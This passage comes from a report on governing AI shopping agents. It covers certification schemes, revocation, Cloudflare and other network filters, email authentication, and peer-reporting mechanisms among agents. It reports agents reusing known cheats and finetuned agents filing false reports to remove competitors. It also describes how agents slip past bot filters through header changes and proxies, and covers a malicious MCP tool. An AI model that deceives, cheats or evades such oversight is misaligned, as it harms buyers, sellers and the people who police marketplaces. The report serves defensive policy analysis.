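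Stone also allows a score after only ten tests. An agent that passed all ten would score 100, yet its failure rate could be as high as 26%. Ten tests are too few to detect a change reliably. If an update made an agent fail 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 40% in ten tests and 95% in 60. The draft sensibly forbids marketplaces from calling a tested agent "Safety Certified".

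SwarmScore has no official standing. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company behind the scheme, and submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual. The draft expired in September 2026. Stone planned to check whether agents with higher scores cause fewer real incidents, but the draft contains no results.

An open marketplace would also have trouble running the tests, because it can't open a private session with an agent it doesn't host. It could instead test selling agents by messaging them while posing as a buyer. To test a shopping agent, it could become a customer of its operator and give the agent shopping tasks, or put up a decoy listing and cancel any orders that real people place.

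### Withdrawing a certificate

When a certified agent fails a retest, the certifier has to revoke its certificate, and shops have to find out. A shop can ask the certifier for the certificate's status and reuse the answer for a set period. Suppose an update makes an agent fail in 1% of its 100,000 daily transactions. As many as 1,000 failures could follow the revocation if shops reuse each answer for 24 hours, compared with about 42 if they reuse it for an hour. Alternatively, the certifier can issue certificates that last a day and stop renewing them if the agent fails a retest.

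Shops also need a rule for when the certifier's server is down. They can admit agents with a low spending cap until it returns. Admitting every agent without a cap would reward a fraudster for attacking the server, and refusing every agent would shut out honest ones during an ordinary outage.

The certifier should match the revocation to the fault. A bug in one release justifies withdrawing that release's certificate, while an operator that hid a change should lose all of its certificates. Other agents may also need retesting, because removing the first offender from a marketplace would not undo what they had already learned from it. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

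### Why less trustworthy websites had more trust seals

Revoking a certificate costs the certifier money if the company that holds it is a paying customer. The best evidence of where this can lead comes from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year for privacy seals they displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's customers with about half a million popular sites, using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor for spam, unwanted software and other hazards. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

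A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's counts, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites but 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

When a certifier hardly checks applicants, dishonest ones have the most reason to apply. TRUSTe, for example, relied mainly on sites' own assessments and did not restrict how much email they sent or what software they offered. A site could therefore keep its bad practices and still get the seal, and it had more to gain from the seal than a well-known shop that visitors already trusted. This is the reverse of the participation model, in which operators stay out if joining would make them give up profitable misconduct.

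The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are based on the assumption that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit until the public noticed.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because a certifier can reject its worst applicants and still admit a group that is worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so its narrow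 scope was no defence.

TRUSTe also did little after certification. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward led it to require a change or an on-site audit. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

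BBBOnLine, a competing seal programme, checked applicants more thoroughly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, but the sample was too small to show a statistically significant benefit. The checks also created a backlog, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

BBBOnLine charged sites nearly as much as TRUSTe did, so payment by the applicant can't explain the whole difference. A marketplace can check for the same problem by comparing how often certified and uncertified agents break its rules. If certified agents break them at least as often, the marketplace has no reason to give them higher limits.

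### Penalties in the card industry

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses to protect card data. A website that lost a trust seal lost little else, but breaking this standard can make card payments more expensive. Card companies created the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard, but the council imposes no consequences itself (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012). The card brands impose them through their contracts with merchants' banks, which in turn have contracts with the merchants (*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, 2025).

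The bank fines the merchant, according to Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines*. PCI DSS: Pocket Guide's *Compliance and Compliance Programmes* also lists higher processing fees, monthly penalties until the merchant fixes the problem, and further fines after a breach. Because card brands were responsible for much of the cost of fraud, they have a reason to insist on this that TRUSTe lacked.

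The amount of checking depends on the merchant's size. Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels* requires an annual assessment and a formal compliance report from merchants with more than six million Mastercard transactions a year. Those with one million to six million complete an annual self-assessment questionnaire. A similar scheme for agents could reserve the most expensive tests for those that handle the most money.

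Even with these penalties, many businesses do not fully comply. RSI Security's *Who Enforces PCI Compliance?* cites a 2020 Verizon report in which fewer than half of companies fully complied in eight of the previous ten years, with a low of 11.1% in 2012. A company that misses even one requirement is not counted as fully compliant, and the figures don't show how much worse compliance would be without fines. Still, a marketplace should not assume that the threat of penalties from a payment network will keep operators meeting a standard.

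### Certification schemes in late 2026 and who pays

Agents don't yet have an equivalent of PCI DSS. Visa's certification checks whether an agent works properly with Visa's systems, but not whether it deceives anyone. The Know Your Agent plan would cover behaviour too, but its September announcement contained no specifications.

Companies can already get certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These certificates cover the company operating the agent, so an auditor examines the company's procedures rather than how the agent behaves when it makes purchases. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, applies specifically to agents and combines an audit with technical tests.

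Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led work on agent security, identity and interoperability, but it does not certify agents. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed methods for evaluating groups of agents and standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

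The operator normally pays for an ISO audit and chooses the auditor, as websites did with TRUSTe. Stone would instead have the marketplace pay for covert tests. Gray Swan pays for its own public evaluations and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The company behind AIUC-1 links certification to insurance, and an insurer loses money if it covers agents that cause harm.

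Operators could also pay into a common fund while the marketplace assigns the certifier, so that no operator can choose a lenient one. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their most careless decisions and publishing the complaints they receive. At the time, TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

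## Blocking and limiting agents at the network level

Revoking certificates does not affect an operator that never applied for one. But its agent still sends traffic, runs on a computer, and usually relies on a model and tools that other companies supply. A *network-level control* restricts an agent's traffic or hosting without the agent's cooperation. Model providers and tool registries can similarly restrict an agent's access to models and tools.

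| Who holds the control | What they can do | How fast | What they can see | Whom they may hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content delivery network | Refuse, slow or test requests to a site | Within a second for each request | Requests to the sites it serves | People with unusual browsers or shared addresses |
| Hosting company | Suspend a rented server | Minutes, after an investigation that may take days | The customer's account and traffic, but rarely its purpose | Other services on the same account |
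| Model provider | Close an account | Seconds, once it has found the account | What the agent sends to the model and gets back | Everyone whose agent uses that account |
| Tool registry | Withdraw a tool | Minutes for new downloads, longer for installed copies | Published code and download counts | Agents using the tool for honest work |

### Filtering traffic before it reaches a shop

A *content delivery network* (CDN) runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors. A shop points its web address at the CDN, so every request goes there first. The CDN checks the request's network address and headers, and may run a short program in the visitor's browser to look for signs of automation. Cloudflare combines known fingerprints, browser checks and machine-learning models into a score for how likely a request is to be automated, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains. The CDN then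 applies the shop's rule for that score. It can pass the request on, slow it down, set the visitor a test, or refuse the request before it reaches the shop's servers.

Some filters use *proof-of-work* instead of trying to recognise visitors. The visitor's computer must solve a puzzle that takes much more computation to solve than to check. Suppose each page requires one second of processor time. Copying a million pages would then take about 278 hours, which costs $11 at an assumed price of 4 cents an hour. That may discourage bulk copying of pages worth very little, but it won't deter an agent that buys one handbag.

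### Cloudflare's settings from 15 September 2026

More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, according to Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, so its settings matter more than any single shop's. The company sorts AI traffic into three classes by what the software does:

- **Search** collects pages in order to answer questions about them later.
- **Agent** acts for a person, usually in real time. This class includes ChatGPT-User and models that drive a Chrome browser.
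- **Training** collects pages to train or fine-tune a model.

On 15 September Cloudflare replaced its single "Block AI Bots" switch with separate controls for search, training, and agents. For new sites that carry advertising, it now recommends allowing search crawlers, disallowing training, and blocking agents on pages with ads. For all other new sites, it recommends allowing all three. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* describes the recommended settings for sites with ads as blocking by default, and site owners can change them at any time.

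Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. This reasoning is sensible for protecting advertising income but a poor guide to safety. On a marketplace with ads beside its search results, the recommended settings would stop a recognised agent from comparing products but still let it into an ad-free checkout, where it could do more damage. Cloudflare's bot directory has a separate "Transact" label for software that checks out on a user's behalf, but the simple controls don't include it.

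Cloudflare gave companies that run search crawlers better terms. In July, it planned to block crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's, from sites that refuse training. By September it had exempted companies it labels "Accountable", which must let sites opt out of training and AI summaries, show how they use each page, and confirm that opting out of training won't hurt a site's search ranking. Apple, Google and Microsoft got the label, in some cases for promising to comply by a set date. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Bing's support for opting out through robots.txt was still pending.

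The threat of a block may have helped win these promises, though Google already offered a training opt-out. Cloudflare's leverage was also limited because fewer than 1% of the sites it serves block search crawlers, so most of its customers would have been unhappy to lose Google. Agents don't yet have this protection against being blocked, and PYMNTS reports that sites have no opt-out directive for agents and can only block them.

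### What a verified bot has to do

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for verifying a bot. The bot must identify itself reliably, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable name, or a reverse lookup that links its address to its domain. It must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences. Muse would fail the first condition because it doesn't identify itself when it browses.

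A bot can lose its verified status if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, if its operator leaves security holes unpatched, or if an attacker takes over its addresses. Lee and Becker call the loss of trust across so many domains "a deterrent with teeth". It deters only operators that benefit from the status, and that benefit shrank in July, when Cloudflare stopped letting verified bots in by default and let each site decide which classes of bot to admit. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default if it recognises them as bots.

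Cloudflare may not apply the conditions strictly. Its page on verified bots still gives Perplexity-User as an example, although Perplexity says robots.txt generally doesn't apply to that fetcher. Either the example is out of date or Cloudflare makes exceptions. The dashboard doesn't show applicants why they were rejected, so they have to ask Cloudflare's support staff.

### What the filters catch

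In the *FP-Agent* study, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked one of seven agents, and the other six got through. For Claude and Comet, Cloudflare blocked requests from the companies' own servers, but the browser on the user's computer still finished the task. ChatGPT Agent also finished, even though some of its requests were blocked. A shop owner who saw these blocked requests in the logs might have concluded that the controls were working.

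*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test, which sent automated browsers to 2,000 popular websites. On pages served by Cloudflare beyond each site's landing page, sites refused 21.6% of requests from a Chromium browser run by Playwright, a common automation tool, but only 0.5% to 1.0% of requests from two AI agents, which did not use Playwright to navigate. The difference came mostly from Playwright, not the AI model. When the researchers replaced Playwright with a version modified to avoid detection, most of the extra refusals disappeared for the ordinary program as well.

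These figures can't measure the effect of the September settings, because the main agent runs finished by 4 September and the Playwright run came later that month. Sakib and colleagues repeated one agent's run in October and again saw no rise in refusals as the agent moved deeper into sites. But they used 450 sites where that agent had already succeeded, and these were long-established popular sites, while Cloudflare's recommendations target new domains.

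Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, found that changing a request's headers can be enough to get past a filter. They visited 10,000 sites with four browser set-ups and measured block rates of 37% at Cloudflare and 26% at Akamai, compared with 0% to 16% at providers that don't detect bots by default. Headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window, was blocked most often. Three quarters of the blocks that affected only this set-up depended on the headers, which any operator can edit. A filter that relies on headers mostly stops software that doesn't disguise itself, including researchers' crawlers.

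Blocking has been much more common against crawlers. From July 2025 to January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). As a side effect, AI systems may lose more good sources than bad ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 18.0% of reputable news sites refused requests that used an Anthropic crawler's name, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites. An agent checking a seller's reputation could face the same imbalance.

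### How email providers made senders authenticate

Email had a similar problem, because anyone could put any sender's name on a message. Three standards address this using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory.

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving company checks whether the server delivering the message is on the list. It uses the domain in a hidden return address, which can differ from the "From" address that the reader sees.
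2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature that covers the body and chosen headers. The receiver checks it with a public key from the signing domain, which can also differ from the one in the "From" address.
3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. The domain that passed SPF or DKIM has to match the one in the "From" address. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can be to take no action, quarantine them or reject them.

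Suppose a fraudster who owns fraud.example sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM because the fraudster controls the records for fraud.example. It fails DMARC because the domain verified by those checks doesn't match bank.example. If the bank's policy is "reject", the receiver should refuse the message.

All three standards existed by 2012, but many senders had not set them up. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use them from February 2024. Google applied the full rules to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules, and in April began to reject a growing share of them.

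Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended security practices. These self-reported figures measure authentication rather than fraud, and a spammer can authenticate a newly bought domain. Senders could also meet Google's requirements with a DMARC policy that takes no action, which does little to stop others from forging their name. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook's consumer addresses in May 2025.

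The standards have hurt honest users too. In April 2014 Yahoo told receivers to reject any message from a yahoo.com address that failed DMARC. Mailing lists resend messages through their own servers and often change the subject line, so posts by Yahoo users failed the check. Other providers rejected those posts, and some lists then removed the subscribers whose mail had bounced.

### Which conditions agents share with email

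Email rules worked because a few companies ran most of the inboxes that bulk senders wanted to reach, and could withhold delivery. Similarly, a few CDNs, large shops and card networks control much of what a shopping agent needs. They could copy Google's approach to email by announcing an enforcement date, returning temporary errors at first, and only later refusing requests outright.

Shops can't refuse unsigned requests, because their human customers' browsers don't sign them. Google, by contrast, could refuse unauthenticated bulk mail because every legitimate bulk sender was able to set up the three standards. Unlike a message sent through a company's mail server, an agent in a user's own browser has the user's network address, cookies and logins, so it looks like the user in most of the ways a CDN can check.

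A shop could copy the email rule's threshold and require a signature from any account that opens 5,000 pages a day, which no ordinary shopper does. This would catch large scrapers without affecting shoppers, unless the scrapers spread their requests over many accounts. It would also miss an agent that needs only ten pages to deceive a seller.

### Hosting companies and model providers

An agent that runs in a data centre stops when the hosting company suspends its server. Internet providers can also cut off an entire hosting company. The best-known case is McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers directed a large part of the world's spam. When its two internet providers cut it off in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost at once. This gave four months of worthwhile relief, but the spammers found other hosts, and by the end of March 2009 Google's mail-filtering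 service, Postini, measured spam back at its earlier level.

Hosts usually act on complaints because they can see how much traffic a server sends but not whether a shopper approved an order. Some agents have no independent host. Meta runs Muse on its own infrastructure, so a shop complaining to Muse's host would be complaining to its operator.

A model provider can see far more, because the agent sends it instructions and page contents and receives the next step from it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, but a few intrusions had already succeeded. Closing an account takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding the right accounts. The attackers had made that harder by presenting their requests as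 legitimate security testing.

Account closures can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If an operator serves 50,000 users through one account, closing it because of one fraudster stops all 50,000 users' agents. Providers may also cut off access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity that it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's users had broken no rule, and Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice.

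### Withdrawing a compromised tool

Agents with different owners often use the same tools, so an attacker who alters one tool can reach every agent that uses it. Signing protects against some of these attacks. The publisher signs each release, and the software that runs the agent checks the signature before installing it. If someone has changed the file in transit, the check fails. The software can also *pin* a tool, which means recording the hash of the release that the agent's owner reviewed and refusing any other release until someone reviews it.

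A signature is less useful when the attacker has the publisher's login. On 8 September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code, into giving up account details. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, yet Wiz found their code in one in ten of the cloud environments it examined. Pinning would have protected anyone who did not update during those two hours.

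Sometimes the publisher is the attacker. An npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send email, and its first 15 versions were harmless. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that the next version secretly copied every message to an outside address. A valid signature would have shown only that this version came from the same publisher. The package disappeared from npm, but installed copies remained.

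To reach copies that are already installed, a registry needs to publish a list of withdrawn releases that agents' software checks regularly. As with revoked certificates, hourly checks leave much less time for harm than daily ones.

An operator can leave out the check, so this control mostly protects agents whose operators want protection. It also covers only software that the agent downloads. Many tools run on the publisher's server, where the publisher can change the code without issuing a release. The agent's owner can then only respond by cutting the connection.

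### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* automatically halts an activity when it passes a set limit, and allows it again after a pause or a check. It can work without distinguishing agents from people. For example, a shop might stop selling gift cards for 15 minutes whenever orders exceed 65 an hour. This would limit the damage from a fraud the shop didn't yet understand, but honest buyers would also have to wait.

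The familiar example is the US stock market, which introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020. The exchanges can act together because they all use the same index and a regulator approves and enforces their rules.

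Agents can do harm across many platforms without passing the limit on any of them. In an invented example, twenty shops each sell an average of 40 gift cards an hour. If orders arrive at random and independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 6.3. A shop that wants very few false alarms could set its limit four standard deviations above the average, at 65. A fraudster who adds 20 orders an hour at every shop raises each shop's hourly total to about 60, which is usually below the limit, and gets 400 cards an hour across all the shops.

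A shared counter would catch the fraud. Together the shops sell 800 cards an hour with a standard deviation of about 28, so the same rule gives a limit of 913, and the fraud raises the total to 1,200. Real orders aren't independent, because every shop gets busier before Christmas. A shared limit would need to allow for the season, but pooling still helps because random variation is smaller relative to a larger total.

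Nobody keeps such a count for agents. To keep one, shops would have to share sales data with competitors and agree on what to measure. Someone would also need the authority to order a halt on platforms they don't own, an agreed signal for the order, and a rule for who pays for a false alarm. Some companies can halt part of the activity. Meta could stop Muse on every site, and Cloudflare could change its filters for all its customers, but neither can stop another company's agents on sites that Cloudflare doesn't serve.

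A shared halt could also go wrong. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that traders rushed to sell because they feared the halt. With agents, the greater danger may be sabotage, since anyone who knows the limit can place enough orders to trigger a halt during a competitor's busiest hour.

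### Mistakes that many sites share

When a few large companies do the filtering, detection errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose ten shops each turn away 2% of human visitors by mistake. If their errors are unrelated, a shopper rejected by one shop can almost always use another. If all ten use the same detector and it gives the same result for a person's browser each time, the average error rate is still 2%, but the same 2% of people can't shop at any of them.

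Sakib and colleagues' human sample gives some idea of how often sites currently refuse people. Sites refused the 26 participants on 3.0% of the landing pages compared, nearly as often as they refused the agents (3.5%). Beyond the landing page, sites refused them on at most 0.4% of pages. The sample is too small to show which kinds of people have the most trouble.

Blocking or limiting an IP address can affect everyone who shares it. Mobile networks and many internet providers, especially in poorer countries, put hundreds of customers behind a single address. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that sites limited requests from these shared addresses about three times as often as from others, although bots were no more common there.

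Faults in the filter can spread even further. On 18 November 2025, a file used by Cloudflare's bot detection grew too large for its software to handle, and sites across its network, including ChatGPT and X, returned errors for several hours. On some older parts of the network, traffic still got through, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked likely bots also blocked people. Sites may also misjudge their own settings. *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) covers a complaint that a block on AI training had also kept Google out, though the evidence was anecdotal.

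Radsch, in *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, welcomed the greater control that Cloudflare's 2025 block gave publishers but warned about centralised power and possible market dominance. Cloudflare's influence comes partly from the categories it sorts bots into. Its Bot Preference Sync feature writes a site's robots.txt from the three class settings, and site owners can't exempt a single bot without turning the feature off. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* objects that a site may want to admit one company's training crawler and refuse another's. A marketplace likewise needs to be able to refuse a shopping agent that has cheated its sellers while admitting one that hasn't.

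Narrower controls would reduce both problems. Cloudflare now shows some customers which AI assistant made a login or sign-up request, so those customers can act against one account without blocking everyone who uses that assistant. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise still appear as ordinary traffic.

### Agents on their owners' own hardware

Someone who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home has no hosting or model account that a company could close. If they also write their own tools, no registry can withdraw them. The agent's traffic could still be filtered, but its requests come from a household connection, often through an ordinary browser, so they are hard to distinguish from a person's. The internet provider could disconnect the household, but everyone living there would lose access because of what one program did in a marketplace.

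Capping requests from each IP address limits how much an agent that doesn't follow the protocol can do. A determined operator can get around the cap by renting *residential proxies*, which route traffic through other people's home connections. If a shop blocks those addresses, it also blocks the people who live there.

Lee and Becker admit that their system of trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest private rate limiting as one alternative. A visitor might receive a fixed number of anonymous tokens and use one for each request, so a site could cap the visitor's requests without learning who sent them. The cap would fail if the visitor could collect tokens under several identities, which is the Sybil problem again.

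## Detecting violations and penalising them

An agent that gets past a marketplace's traffic controls can still cheat a buyer with one ordinary-looking message. The marketplace can penalise the agent only after detecting the cheating. Because nobody can watch every deal, a marketplace may ask agents to report violations, but an agent that deceives buyers may also lie in its reports.

### Agents that report each other

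Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested peer reporting in three simulated environments, each with its own written norms.

- **Social media.** Each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. The norms come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
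- **Fishery.** Agents choose how many fish to take from a shared lake. The stock regrows, but overfishing can wipe it out. The norms come from a United Nations code and call for sustainable catches and honest reporting.

Half the agents in each simulation were "good", meaning built to comply, and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by *finetuning*, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They used examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. They made other bad agents with three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the second hinted at abusing the reporting system, and the third ordered the agent to abuse it. They tested all four kinds of bad agent in three environments, for a total of 12 settings. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and they ran every configuration with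 8 random seeds.

An agent could report any other agent and give a reason. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. A separate AI model afterwards labelled which agents had actually broken a norm. Its labels matched those of a more expensive AI judge for 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors were more often missed violations than false accusations.

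### When lying in a report pays

Ye and Steinhardt first tried removing every reported agent. In the social media and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to misuse reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, which no good agent did. A second model family, GPT-OSS, produced the same pattern.

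In the fishery, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what each agent gains from a removal. When agents compete for votes, removing any competitor frees votes for the others, so an honest competitor is as good a target as a dishonest one. In the fishery, the agents that take the most fish reduce everyone's future catch the most, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting real offenders.

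This explanation applies only to the finetuned agents. Agents prompted to win whatever the consequences also filed false reports in the fishery, and removed so many participants that the simulations collapsed within three rounds.

Like the advertisers, sellers of the same product each gain when a competitor leaves. A marketplace therefore has reason to check a report from a direct rival more carefully than one from an agent with nothing to gain. Ye and Steinhardt suggest accounting for competition in this way but did not test it.

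### Five ways to handle a report

The researchers compared five mechanisms:

1. **Naive** removes every reported agent.
2. **Checked** has a small AI model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. A false report costs the reporter nothing, so it can try again in the next round.
3. **Backfire** adds a penalty for the reporter. If the model rejects a report, the reporter is out. An honest agent that makes one mistake receives the same penalty as a habitual liar.
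4. **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the accused, and the model investigates only when that total reaches a threshold.
5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but false reports count for more than valid ones, and each further false report counts for more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

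(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is also the threshold for starting an investigation, so one report from a newcomer is enough. The weakness is that an agent can regain lost reputation, so one that files two valid reports for every false one stays at 2/3 indefinitely.

One remedy is to multiply the number of false reports, *f*, by a penalty factor *k*, which Ye and Steinhardt set at 3. EscRepVote replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so with *k* = 3 the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the result for an agent with four valid reports and two false ones.

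| Rule | Weight of the two false reports | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Fixed penalty, *k* = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| EscRepVote, *k* = 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6/16 = 0.38 |

This agent can still start an investigation alone under RepVote, but under the other two rules its report has no effect until another report adds to the total.

The gap widens over time. An agent that wants to lie as often as possible without falling below its starting reputation has to file enough valid reports to make up for the false ones. Ye and Steinhardt's formulas imply that it could file 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, 42 with the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

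The same arithmetic eventually lowers the reputations of honest agents. Suppose an agent tries to report accurately but is wrong 5% of the time. Its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it began, but falls to 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The marketplace would end up ignoring its most experienced honest reporters. The simulations' fifteen rounds are probably too few to show this. A marketplace that used EscRepVote for years could avoid the problem by letting old false reports expire.

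### How the five mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of bad agents and the share of good agents that each mechanism removed over the rounds. They combined these into a score where random removal gets 1 and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
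| Checked | 0.92 | 2 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4 | 11 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the twelfth, social media with agents told to win at all costs, it came third with 3.25, behind scores of 3.26 and 3.38. Differences that small mean little, because EscRepVote's score in another setting moved from 2.76 to 3.40 when the researchers reran it with four seeds instead of eight.

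Backfire won in more settings than EscRepVote, but all five of its wins came against agents whose prompts mentioned abusing reports. These agents file so many false reports that a rule against false reporting removes them quickly. Against finetuned agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than random removal. EscRepVote never did badly, so it is the better choice for a marketplace that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces.

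Investigations cost money too. EscRepVote used less of the checking model's time than Checked did in 8 of the 12 settings, because it ignored many reports from agents with poor records. The checking model was very small, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool it. Reports were voluntary, so violations that nobody reported went unpunished. The researchers suggest requiring each agent to review another agent chosen at random from time to time.

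### Removed agents that come back

In these simulations, a removed agent stays removed. An open marketplace can't count on that, because the operator may simply register again. Suppose that

- *V* is the value to the operator of its agent's standing in the marketplace,
- *e* is the cost of regaining that standing under a new identity,
- *p* is the chance that the marketplace detects a violation, and
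- *g* is what the operator gains from the violation.

A removed operator can either accept the loss of *V* or pay *e* to return, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Removal therefore deters a violation only if

*p* × min(*V*, *e*) > *g*

In an invented example, an agent's standing is worth $500, a new identity costs $2, cheating gains $20, and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected penalty is $1, half the cost of a new identity, so the operator cheats. Perfect detection would raise the penalty only to $2. Making membership more valuable would not help either, because the operator never loses the $500.

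An identity could plausibly cost as little as $2. Vendors sell the text-message codes that many sites require from new accounts, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $0.12 for Amazon and $0.08 for Shopify. Across platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. These prices cover only one step of registration, and some codes don't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another.

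The marketplace can add a penalty that a new identity doesn't avoid, such as a deposit *D* that the operator forfeits if the marketplace finds a violation. The condition becomes

*p* × (min(*V*, *e*) + *D*) > *g*

With the same numbers, 0.5 × ($2 + *D*) has to exceed $20, so the deposit must be more than $38. If the marketplace holds each payment until the buyer has had time to complain, an operator that gets caught also loses the $20 gain, and any deposit above $18 is enough.

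### Making newcomers pay their dues

Without deposits, a marketplace can raise *e* by treating every newcomer with suspicion. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the resulting loss. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name.

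If players have to keep their names, almost everyone cooperates, because others will cheat anyone who has just cheated. If they can change names freely, cheaters can escape this punishment. Cooperation then survives under a convention that Friedman and Resnick call *paying your dues*, in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. A player with a good record has no reason to change names, since that would mean paying the dues again.

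The dues fall on honest newcomers as well. If a share *a* of players leaves each period and new ones replace them, the average payoff is

1 − *a* / (2 − *a*)

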